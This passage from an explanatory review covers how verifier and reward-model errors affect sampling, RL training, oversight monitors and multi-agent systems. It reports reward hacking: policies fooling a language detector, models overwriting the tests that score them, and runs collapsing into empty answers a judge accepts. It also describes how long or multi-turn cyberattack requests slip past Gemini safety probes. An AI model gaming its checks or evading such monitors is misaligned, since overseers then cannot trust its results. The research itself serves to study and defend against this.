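where TPR and FPR are the verifier's true and false positive rates. For a given problem, this is also the limit on accuracy with unlimited samples. The table shows the limit for a verifier that accepts every right answer.

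| Chance that one answer is right | Limit with FPR of 2% | Limit with FPR of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 85% | 98% |
| 1% | 34% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 33% |

A 2% false positive rate barely matters when half the answers are right. But when only one answer in a hundred is right, 10,000 samples contain 100 right answers, and the verifier also accepts 198 wrong ones. Drawing more samples increases both numbers in the same proportion. False negatives are less serious. If the verifier never accepts a wrong answer, rejecting half the right ones only doubles the average number of samples needed.

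Developers sample heavily when right answers are rare. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems, and for many problems only a small fraction were right.

Stroebl and colleagues measured the limit on programming tasks. They used the original tests of HumanEval and MBPP as the verifier and the extended tests to check whether accepted programs were correct, with at least 200 samples per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. Programs that passed the original tests were more often wrong when they came from weaker models. Several of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited sampling.

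False positives also become more common with each attempt, because easy tasks are soon out of the way and hard ones remain. Stroebl and colleagues describe this with a simple model based on the results of Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Working through these numbers gives:

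| Attempts allowed | Right program | Wrong program | Nothing accepted | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 33% | 45 points |
| 2 | 64% | 17% | 18% | 47 points |
| 3 | 67% | 21% | 12% | 46 points |
| Unlimited | 72% | 28% | 0% | 43 points |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the best number of attempts is two, even if computing is free. In the actual HumanEval results, with the harm set at four times the benefit, the best number was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison. It was much higher for some other ratios and models.

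The loss may be smaller than these results suggest. The extended tests may reject some acceptable programs, as Zhang found on MBPP, and those programs would be wrongly counted as false positives. Stroebl and colleagues removed tasks with obvious faults in the extended tests but acknowledge that many remaining tasks do not specify how to handle unusual inputs.

Zhou and colleagues found that their judges caught the mistakes of weaker models more easily. On a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering answers with GPT-4o reduced the gap between a 9-billion-parameter model and a 27-billion-parameter one from 10.3 points to 2.5. This is compatible with the finding of Stroebl and colleagues, because Zhou and colleagues report the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects, while Stroebl and colleagues report the share of accepted programs that are wrong. The second share can be higher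 for a weak model because it produces fewer right programs, even if the tests catch its mistakes just as often.

Many reward models give a score instead of a verdict, and developers choose the answer with the highest score. As they sample more answers, the choice depends on an ever smaller fraction with extreme scores. Suppose 1 in 1,000 right answers and 1 in 1,000 wrong answers receive the top score. Among those answers, the score cannot distinguish right from wrong, however well it separates the rest. Dorner and colleagues (2026) proved that the limit on accuracy depends on how the scorer performs where its false positive rate is close to zero. Gupta and Joshi explain that tests with few samples cannot predict this limit.

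### Limits of fixed samples

A fixed sample measures rare errors poorly. If a verifier rejects all of 300 independent wrong answers, its false positive rate could still be about 1%, since a verifier with that rate would reject all 300 5% of the time. The table of sampling limits shows how much the difference between a 2% and a 0.2% false positive rate can matter when right answers are rare.

A larger sample of the same kind reduces this uncertainty. But no ordinary set of mathematics solutions includes a lone colon, so an audit could find a judge highly accurate and still miss that it accepts a lone colon as a solution. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) also warn, in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that a reward model's accuracy on standard benchmarks may not match its usefulness for selecting answers or training a policy.

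Gupta and Joshi note that almost all published error rates for verifiers come from fixed sets of outputs. They suspect that these rates understate how often a policy in training produces exploitable false positives, but nobody has measured this directly. To do so, developers would have to draw new samples from the policy throughout training and check the verifier's verdicts by a more reliable method, as Agnihotri and Kapoor did with an answer key.

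## Experiments on training a policy against a verifier that errs

An audit measures how often a verifier is wrong, but the effect of those errors on a policy also depends on the training algorithm, which treats every verdict as correct. In one widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the policy generates several answers to a problem and the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

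### How random errors weaken the signal

Suppose that a verifier's errors are random, with a true positive rate of TPR and a false positive rate of FPR. An answer with true reward r\* then has an expected reward of

E[r̃ | r\*] = FPR + J × r\*

where J is Youden's index, TPR − FPR. Let the TPR be 0.9 and the FPR 0.3, so that J is 0.6. A right answer earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.3. If a quarter of the answers to a problem are right, the group average is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.45. Subtracting it leaves +0.45 for a right answer and −0.15 for a wrong one. With a perfect verifier, the average would be 0.25 and the two values +0.75 and −0.25. The false positive rate cancels because it is part of every answer's expected reward, and the remaining signal is exactly 0.6 times the clean one.

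GRPO normally also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) shows that random errors then shrink the signal to J × σ/σ̃ of its clean size, where σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the true and the observed rewards. In the example, this factor is 0.52. It falls to 0.13 if only 1% of the answers are right, so random errors remove most of the signal on the hardest problems.

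### A change of direction at J = 0

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, built a model of a whole training run from the same quantities. They sort a policy's answers to a problem into a few recurring methods, each of them right or wrong, and follow p, the share of answers that are right. In the simplest version, p changes at the rate

dp/dt = η × (J/σ̃) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Every other term is positive, so J alone decides the direction. When J is above 0, p rises towards 1. When J is 0, p only drifts. When J is below 0, the verifier accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, and p falls towards 0. Any positive J leads to the same end point, so Rad and colleagues concluded that noise changes the rate of learning but not its "fate". By their estimate, a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed.

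They tested the model by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs for 10,239 problems. They treated the test suites' results as the truth and flipped them at random to set the error rates. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run, with eight programs per problem. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems at the first attempt.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training |
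|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The direction changed at J = 0, as the model predicts. The collapse at −0.1 was very large for such a weak signal. Rad and colleagues suspect that the training software contributed to it. The software gives no reward to answers over the maximum length, so if answers grow longer as the policy gets worse, the false negative rate rises and J falls further.

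At a J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The policy gained 1.8 points when the verifier made only false positives and 3.2 points when it made only false negatives. Rad and colleagues relate this to their formula for the end of training. But in that formula, errors disappear faster when the verifier makes only false positives, the case that did worse.

The start of training offers a better explanation. For a problem that the policy solves 12.8% of the time, J/σ̃ is 1.56 with false negatives only and 0.68 with false positives only, because rewards vary less when most answers get none. In groups of only eight answers, the advantage of false negatives shrinks to about 25%.

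Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that seems to contradict the prediction for J = 0. Purely random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers disagree about the cause. The model may have seen the benchmark before, since it could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems from their first 60%. Alternatively, the algorithm's limit on the size of updates may have strengthened behaviors the model already had. Either way, a rise in benchmark accuracy does not prove that the verifier supplied useful information.

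### Slower learning or a lower final accuracy

Rad and colleagues' runs cannot show whether noise only delays learning. After 1,410 steps, the policies trained with noisy rewards still trailed the one trained with clean rewards, and Rad and colleagues say they take no position on where longer runs would end.

Their claim also applies only to training without a penalty for departing from the original model. With one, a weaker signal leaves the policy closer to that model. If the algorithm does not divide by the standard deviation, the formula given earlier implies that the best policy multiplies the original odds of a right answer by e^(J/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose 20% of the original model's answers are right and β is 0.2. The final share of right answers is 97% with a perfect verifier, 83% with a J of 0.6 and 53% with a J of 0.3, however long training lasts.

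El Mansouri and colleagues proved that the end point is also strictly lower under GRPO with a fixed penalty, and Rad and colleagues reached a similar result for their model. But the loss may be very small. In the example above, a β of 0.05 gives 99% correct answers even when J is 0.3.

El Mansouri and colleagues found much larger losses than that for some models. They trained small models on mathematics with randomly flipped rewards for a fixed number of passes through the data, then measured final accuracy against the true answers. GSM8K contains school problems and MATH contains harder ones.

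| Model and task | No errors | J = 0.7 | J = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9% | 39.7% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% |

With the same error rates, Qwen3-4B lost 27 points and Llama-3.2-3B lost almost nothing, perhaps because Llama gains little even from clean training. Some losses may also be inflated because, according to Gupta and Joshi, these runs left out the usual limit on update size. They report that restoring it in a short test raised accuracy with noisy rewards by about 6 points.

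Other studies found more tolerance of wrong rewards, though not for every model. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues inverted the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes J 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were inverted. J was 0.4 in that case, so under Rad and colleagues' model, learning should at worst have been slow.

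The distribution of errors within a group also matters. When Plesner and colleagues, also cited by Gupta and Joshi, inverted all the verdicts in up to 15% of groups, performance stayed within 2 points of the clean result. Inverting 10% of individual verdicts lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, even though J was higher. This is probably because a single wrong verdict can create a contrast where none exists. In a group of eight wrong answers, one mistaken acceptance lies 2.6 standard deviations above the average, so the algorithm reinforces it strongly. Inverting all eight verdicts leaves them identical, so the algorithm learns nothing from that group.

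In the ideal case of random errors, no penalty and unlimited training, noise therefore only delays learning. A developer with a fixed budget should expect lower final accuracy, and J alone does not predict how much lower.

Wrong answer keys are a different problem because each error stays attached to its question and does not average out. Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with a model's own wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that the loss, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, grew from 1.5 points with 10% of the answers replaced to 9.8 points with all replaced. Even in the full replacement, 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers turned out to be right.

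### Errors that the policy can reach

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic verifier errors on a task where they knew whether each answer was right. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add three to six decimal numbers. With a perfect verifier, both models improved from about 20% to 90% accuracy in 500 steps. Egashira and colleagues then added one kind of error at a time.

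Moderate random errors delayed learning without much effect on the final result. Systematic false negatives had a similar effect because the policy learned to avoid them. In the most extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and OLMo learned to fool the language detector, and both then improved at the math problems. But if a verifier rejects every answer on one subject, the policy gets no signal on that subject however it answers.

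Systematic false positives did lasting damage. In one test, the verifier accepted any answer within a certain distance of the right one. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer. Almost all answers then earned the same reward, so the policy stopped improving at a mediocre level.

In other tests, the verifier accepted any answer containing a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% and 0.6% for two such words, compared with 85.6% for clean training. The policies adopted the whole style of answer that went with the word, rather than just inserting it into their usual answers. The first word fitted ordinary step-by-step reasoning, so the policy kept most of its skill. The second went with a style in which the model presented an invented number as the result of a calculation, and the policy lost the ability to add.

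Egashira and colleagues measured this association with what they call the conditional advantage. For a feature t that triggers false acceptance, it is

C(t) = average of A\*(y) over the answers y that contain t

where A\*(y) is the advantage that answer y would have under a perfect verifier, meaning its reward relative to its group. C(t) is positive if answers with the feature are right more often than average. The researchers then repeated the experiment with many short phrases, which they chose from those in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers.

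Common phrases led to collapse when C(t) was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Less common phrases with a positive C(t) could still spread, because the policy learned them along with right answers. Those with a negative C(t) died out, because training on right answers made them rarer before the policy could exploit them. The harm therefore depends on how easily the policy reaches the error and what else it learns before then.

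A verifier with a lower error rate at the start of training can even lead to a worse final result. When Egashira and colleagues changed the tolerant verifier to accept near misses on only one side of the right answer, it accepted fewer wrong answers, but the final result was worse, especially for OLMo. This is probably because the one-sided reward pushed the policy to overestimate or underestimate every sum.

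They also tried replacing the faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. Where training would have plateaued, using the perfect verifier on one step in ten was enough to make learning only slower, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the policy kept triggering the error while also giving correct answers. The faulty verifier then accepted every answer and gave no learning signal, so all further learning came from the steps with the perfect verifier.

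The errors in these experiments were artificial, and natural ones vary more in their effects. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied false positives already present in a deployed test suite, the MBPP tests described earlier. Gupta and Joshi report that these errors raised the training reward by about 8 points but made almost no difference to accuracy on separate problems. The policy apparently found no repeatable way to exploit them. A model judge was much easier to exploit. Five of ten training runs on mathematics against one such judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

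Earlier training can also make a verifier's error easier for a policy to exploit. Khalifa and colleagues, again according to Gupta and Joshi, trained models in a setting where a policy could overwrite the tests that scored it. Two of eight models learned to do so during reinforcement learning, and their true performance stalled. The researchers then first trained six models on worked examples, 1.2% of which contained this cheating. Two of these models were cheating within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed.

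### Over-optimisation and rubrics

Over-optimisation was already known from work on reward models. In 2022, Gao and colleagues trained policies against reward models and tracked true quality separately. Quality rose with the reward model's score at first, then declined as the score kept rising. Their study gave other researchers a way to measure the effect and compare it between models.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same curve in a newer kind of reward. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, such as "mentions when to see a doctor", and a judge model decides which criteria an answer meets. The reward is

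R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

where sₖ is 1 if the answer meets criterion k and 0 otherwise, and wₖ is the weight of that criterion. The training judge was GPT-4o-mini. Every 20 steps, Yang and colleagues had the training judge and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the policy's answers on a separate benchmark. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, too expensive for scoring every answer in training.

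When they trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points by step 600. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. These declines did not show up in the reward on the training questions, which averaged 98% on medicine and 95% on science over the last 200 steps.

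A fixed difference in strictness between the judges cannot explain why one score fell while the other rose, because a stricter judge would give lower scores throughout. The stronger judge could still have made more mistakes as the policy changed, so Yang and colleagues looked at the answers and found that they had become more uniform and template-like. This fits the rubrics, which repeat generic criteria such as "well-organized" across many questions. A policy that finds a superficial way to satisfy one of these criteria earns the reward on every question that uses it.

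Their remedy, rubric dropout, drops a random part of each rubric at every step. All 16 answers to a question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. The table gives the stronger judge's average score between steps 400 and 600.

| Model and subject | Full rubric | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
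| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. The 8B science run lost 21.5 points after its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 with half the criteria dropped. Stopping the full-rubric run at its peak would have given 67.5%, ten points more than the late average with dropout. But finding the peak requires an independent judge, while dropout needs no additional judging.

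Criteria that repeat each other weaken the method. If three criteria express the same requirement and each is dropped independently with a 50% chance, the requirement disappears one time in eight. Dropping similar criteria together removes the requirement half the time, and this change further improved the stronger judge's score.

It is less clear why dropout helps. On average, it only scales every answer's relative value by the same factor. It mainly adds noise, especially for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established cause.

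### What a training record cannot reveal

Yang and colleagues detected the decline with a second judge. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that detecting such a decline requires some information from outside the training run. They divide the answers the verifier accepts into right and wrong ones, both of which earn the same reward.

Accepted errors can crowd out right answers even though the reward does not favour them. In the simplest case, a policy chooses among a right answer, an accepted error and a rejected answer, each with its own adjustable score. Let p_G be the probability of the right answer and p_H that of the accepted error. The logarithm of p_H/p_G then changes at the rate

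(1 − p_G − p_H) × (p_H − p_G)

Training reinforces each kind of accepted answer in proportion to how often it occurs, so the more common kind makes up a growing share. In a neural network, the outcome also depends on how much learning one kind of answer makes the other more likely.

To prove that the record cannot reveal the errors, suppose a verifier checks only the last two digits of an answer, and the policy answers a problem sometimes with 4719 and sometimes with 8219.

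1. Imagine two training runs with the same verifier, starting model and random choices. The right answer is 4719 in one run and 8219 in the other.
2. Both runs start with the same policy, so they produce the same answers. The verifier accepts both numbers in either run, so the rewards are the same as well.
3. The same rewards lead to the same update, so the two policies are still identical at the next step. Repeating the argument for every step shows that the complete training records are identical.
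4. A monitor that uses only the record must give the same judgement of 4719 in both runs, so it is wrong in one of them.

The same reasoning applies to a monitor that only has to detect whether the verifier accepted any errors. A run in which both numbers are acceptable answers would leave the same record as a run in which only one is, so the monitor must either raise a false alarm in the first or miss the errors in the second. Any method that relies on the record is also unable to guarantee fewer errors without losing right answers, because making 8219 rarer helps if 4719 is the right answer but hurts if 8219 is.

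Better logging would not help, because the record in this proof may already contain every prompt, answer, verdict, gradient and parameter value. The usual penalty for departing from the original model limits the change in the probability of accepted errors to at most √(K/2), where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy has moved from the original. When K is 0.02, the limit is 10 percentage points. But the penalty does not solve the problem, because it depends only on the policy and the original model, so it provides no information about which accepted answers to discourage.

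The proof makes two simplifying assumptions, that the verifier stays the same and that it accepts every right answer. Dropping the second would not help the monitor, since false negatives only add possibilities that fit the record. The important assumption is that, as far as the monitor knows, any accepted answer could be right or wrong. A person or model that solves the problem knows whether 4719 is right. The result therefore rules out a guarantee based on the verifier's feedback alone. A monitor with knowledge of the subject may still succeed, and even one without it may be right in a particular case.

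### Correcting the policy with audits

Audits show whether some of the answers accepted by the verifier are right. Adjusting the policy to make the errors found in audits less likely can also make right answers less likely, because right answers and accepted errors depend on the same parameters.

Moya and colleagues avoid this by removing part of the correction. Let g be the direction in parameter space that raises the acceptance rate fastest, and h the direction that raises the probability of audited errors fastest. Ordinary training follows g. The corrected version adds

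u = −λ × (h − (h·g/‖g‖²) × g)

where λ sets the strength. The subtraction in the brackets removes the part of h that lies along g, so the correction has no immediate effect on the acceptance rate. Every accepted answer is either right or an error, so whatever probability the correction takes from the errors goes to right answers.

The guarantee holds only if the audits cover every error the policy makes and the correction outweighs the reward's incentive to make them. Auditing only some of the errors can also work if they are similar enough to the rest that discouraging them discourages the rest too. A developer can audit randomly chosen answers and weight each result by the inverse of its probability of selection, which gives the right correction on average. But if that probability is very small, the weights become large and any single update may go in the wrong direction.

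In a small simulated problem, the outcome of ordinary training depended on the initial share of errors among accepted answers. At 10%, accuracy rose throughout the recorded period. At 30%, it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start. Yet the acceptance rate increased in all three cases. In a related test with a neural network, the obvious correction at first reduced both errors and right answers, while Moya and colleagues' version reduced errors and increased right answers.

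They then trained a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% right answers, 30% copied hints and 40% rejected answers, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO. On test problems, the verifier then accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were right. With the correction and an audit of every accepted answer, 97.2% were right. Auditing a random quarter of the accepted answers instead gave 95.2%.

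This test favoured audits. All the errors came from copying the hint, so each audited error was a good guide to the others, and the audit labels were exact. A policy that makes many unrelated errors would need wider coverage. A quarter is also a large share for people to check. In a run like Egashira and colleagues', with 256 answers at each step, it would mean up to 64 checks per step.

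## Evidence from working multi-stage oversight systems

An experiment on one hand-off usually holds the rest of the system fixed. In a working system, several learned parts feed one another, so a later part may correct an early error, be unaffected by it or make it worse. Measuring how much an error affects the final result therefore requires observing the whole system, not just testing its parts separately.

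However, such observations rarely identify a cause. Developers seldom build a control system that differs in only one respect, and they often change the data, the model and the training method together between versions. They also choose which results to publish. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 of Anthropic's agents reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. This shows that a very large team can finish a long task, but not how often such teams fail. A formal proof is also a favourable case, because a proof checker can verify each part and no agent has to trust another's work.

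### Summarising a book in stages

OpenAI built an early system of this kind to help people oversee tasks that take too long to judge directly. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. A person needed more than 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarise it. Splitting the task into pieces made a single human contribution more than 50 times quicker.

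The model could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, so a fixed program divided the work into a tree:

1. The program splits the book into passages of about 600 tokens, the leaves of the tree. An average book has about 200, and the model summarises each in at most 128 tokens.
2. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarises the combined text. This leaves about 20 summaries.
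3. The model summarises those in groups of up to eight, then summarises the results to produce one summary of the book.

At every level, the model also receives earlier summaries from the same level, so it has some idea of the story so far.

The labellers, whom OpenAI paid to write and judge summaries, first wrote examples for the model to imitate. They then chose between pairs of the model's summaries, and these choices supplied the preferences for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Above the leaves, the text to be summarised consisted of lower-level summaries written by the best model available at the time. The labellers judged each new summary only against that text, not the book, so they treated the lower-level summaries as correct.

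Labellers could not consult the original text, so some errors were invisible to them. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the main character's hand, meaning he wants to dance with her. The model saw only that passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". A labeller at the next level would have had to accept the proposal as fact. Wu and colleagues thought that letting labellers consult the original text might have reduced the build-up of errors, but decided against it because the model could not read that much text and the labellers' work would have been harder.

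### Errors passing up the tree

For the final test, two labellers read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%. On average its summaries were much worse than the human ones, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir did not mention his presidency.

Ratings for whole books were clearly lower than ratings for the tasks at any single level. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulated from level to level. If each of four levels kept 90% of its statements accurate and none repaired a mistake from below, only 66% of the statements in the final summary would be accurate, but a labeller checking any one level would see 90% accuracy. Raters who have just read a whole novel may also judge a short summary more harshly than raters comparing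 one with a page of notes, which could explain part of the drop.

A test with a separate question-answering model also suggests that the last step lost information. The model's answers overlapped more with the reference answers when it received the summaries from one level below the top (a score of 21.0) than the final summary (18.5). But the lower-level summaries are longer in total, so some loss was unavoidable.

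### Training from the leaves upward

The summariser was trained on inputs written by an earlier model, but in use it received its own summaries. Each round of training changed its leaf summaries and therefore the inputs at every higher level. Wu and colleagues expected this drift to be worst high in the tree and late in the book. They did not measure it systematically, but they found that more training on the leaves generally improved the ratings one level up, so the better inputs apparently helped more than their unfamiliarity hurt.

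Because of the drift, they trained from the bottom up. They began with summarizing the opening passages of each book, then added combining those summaries, and finally sampled tasks from the whole tree. They had no fixed rule for when to start the next stage, and did so when the summaries looked good enough.

The last stage brought no clear benefit. A model trained only on the opening part of the tree did about as well on full books as one trained on the whole tree. With still more training on the whole tree, the largest model became noticeably worse. Wu and colleagues offer several possible reasons:

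- Labellers agreed with each other less when the input summaries were incoherent, so the training signal was noisier higher in the tree.
- Only about a third of the reinforcement learning tasks were leaf summaries, although these are by far the most common task in use.
- The cost of computing kept the researchers from tuning the largest models.

They could not rule out a software bug or chance either, so the comparison is weak evidence about the mismatch itself. It does suggest that realistic inputs can come with less reliable targets, as they did for Hu and Ji's retriever. The training also rewarded each summary separately, so a leaf summary got no reward for being useful at the next level.

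### Probes for Gemini

The book summariser used one model at every level. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google (2026) studied a filter that combines a probe with a full language model. They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Running a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as using a language model to classify the request.

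The training data included ordinary short requests, harmless security questions that resemble attacks, attacks labelled by experts, and synthetic multi-turn conversations, some of which gradually became malicious. Most of the probes were not trained on long prompts. To test how they handled such prompts, the researchers placed requests before, after or inside large amounts of computer code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, while the short attacks had fewer than 10,000. These long prompts were stand-ins for real traffic, so error rates in deployment may differ.

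| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| Highest average in any short window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
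| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages a score over all tokens. Suppose 100 tokens of an attack score 10 each and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is 0.1, just enough to flag the prompt if the threshold is zero. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost −1. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but hundreds of thousands of irrelevant tokens can still outweigh the attack.

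Taking the highest score instead of the average prevents this dilution but can create false alarms, because a longer prompt is more likely to contain a misleading token. One such probe missed only 0.4% of long attacks but flagged 7.8% of harmless long prompts, compared with 0.3% of harmless short ones. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected averages scores within windows of ten tokens and then takes the highest average. It worked on long prompts despite having none in its training data. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

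Neither solution helped much with multi-turn conversations. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks in them, about three times its miss rate on short attacks, even though its training had included similar conversations. Another probe missed only 5% but flagged 75% of the harmless conversations.

Google used the findings in deciding which probes to deploy. The error rates come from the researchers' test sets, so they show which design handles a given change in the input but don't measure how many attacks the filter stops in practice.

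### Testing the language model on the cases it receives

Kramár and colleagues also combined the selected probe with a language model. The system allows requests that the probe scores below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper threshold, and sends the rest to the language model. In one version, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 8% of the requests, and the system's error was lower than that of either classifier alone. Another version had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

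The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so the size of the benefit is unclear. But passing more requests to the language model eventually raised the measured error. This suggests the probe's extreme scores were more reliable than the language model's verdicts on the same requests.

A language model's average accuracy does not show how well it will do in a system where a probe screens requests first, because the requests the probe forwards are not typical. In the following invented example, the language model judged all 10,000 requests as a test, and the probe would forward 800 of them.

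| Requests | Harmful | Harmful and flagged | Harmless | Harmless but flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe decides | 80 | 78 | 9,120 | 21 |
| Probe passes on | 20 | 12 | 780 | 78 |
| All | 100 | 90 | 9,900 | 99 |

Across all requests, the language model catches 90% of the harmful ones and flags 1% of the harmless ones. A developer who applied these rates to the 800 requests would expect it to catch 18 attacks and raise about 8 false alarms, so 70% of its flags would be correct. It actually catches 12 attacks and raises 78 false alarms, so only 13% are correct. Requests that are hard for the probe, such as a defensive security question that looks like an attack, are often hard for the language model too.

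The developer therefore has to test the language model on the requests that the probe passes on, and repeat the test whenever the probe or its thresholds change. The combined error also has to include the probe's own mistakes at extreme scores, because the language model never receives those requests. Kramár and colleagues measured the combined error, but they used the test results to find the best trade-off, so the error reported for it may be slightly too low.

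### Independent and centrally checked agents

In a team of AI agents, one agent's report becomes part of another's input. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of organising such teams using the same tools, prompts and computing budget, which makes it closer to a controlled experiment than most reports on working systems. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, with tasks that included financial analysis, web research, software repair and planning in the game Minecraft.

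Independent agents worked separately, and the system joined their outputs without checking them. In centralised teams, a coordinating agent assigned work and checked the results. The study's best-known figures are "error amplification" factors of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised teams. The failure ratios below are calculated from the average success rates.

| Structure | Tasks solved | Failures relative to one agent | Reported amplification factor |
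|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Central coordinator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Coordinator plus direct exchange | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Independent agents failed about 1.2 times as often as a single agent. Kim and colleagues give a range of about 1.1 to 1.3 for the increase in failed tasks. The factor of 17 is an estimate, based on the text the agents produced, of the extra work caused by coordination failures, not of how often the agents failed.

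A simple bound supports the lower reading. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) considers n agents that each handle a separate part of a task and fail independently with probability p. If any failure spoils the result, the team fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is never more than np, so it can't fail more than n times as often as one agent. With four agents and p = 0.1, the team fails 3.4 times as often. A ratio of 17.2 would need at least 18 agents, and the largest teams in the study had nine.

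Independent agents send each other no messages, so one agent's error cannot mislead another, but they have no way to correct errors. Centralised teams made fewer errors of some kinds. For example, they left out needed information in 8.3% of cases, compared with 24.1% for independent agents. Yet they solved no more tasks overall than a single agent, partly because coordination used some of the fixed budget.

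The benefit also depended on the task. Central coordination raised average success in financial analysis from 35% to 63%, because agents could research different parts of a question at the same time. In Minecraft planning, where each step depends on the one before, central coordination lowered success from 57% to 28%.

Kim and colleagues then tested whether the amplification factor helped predict success after accounting for other differences between the teams. On its own it did not, and they concluded that efficiency and overhead explained the results better. But the analysis used only five values of the factor, one for each structure across all tasks, so it could hardly separate the effect of errors from other differences between the structures.

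### Following a planted error through a team

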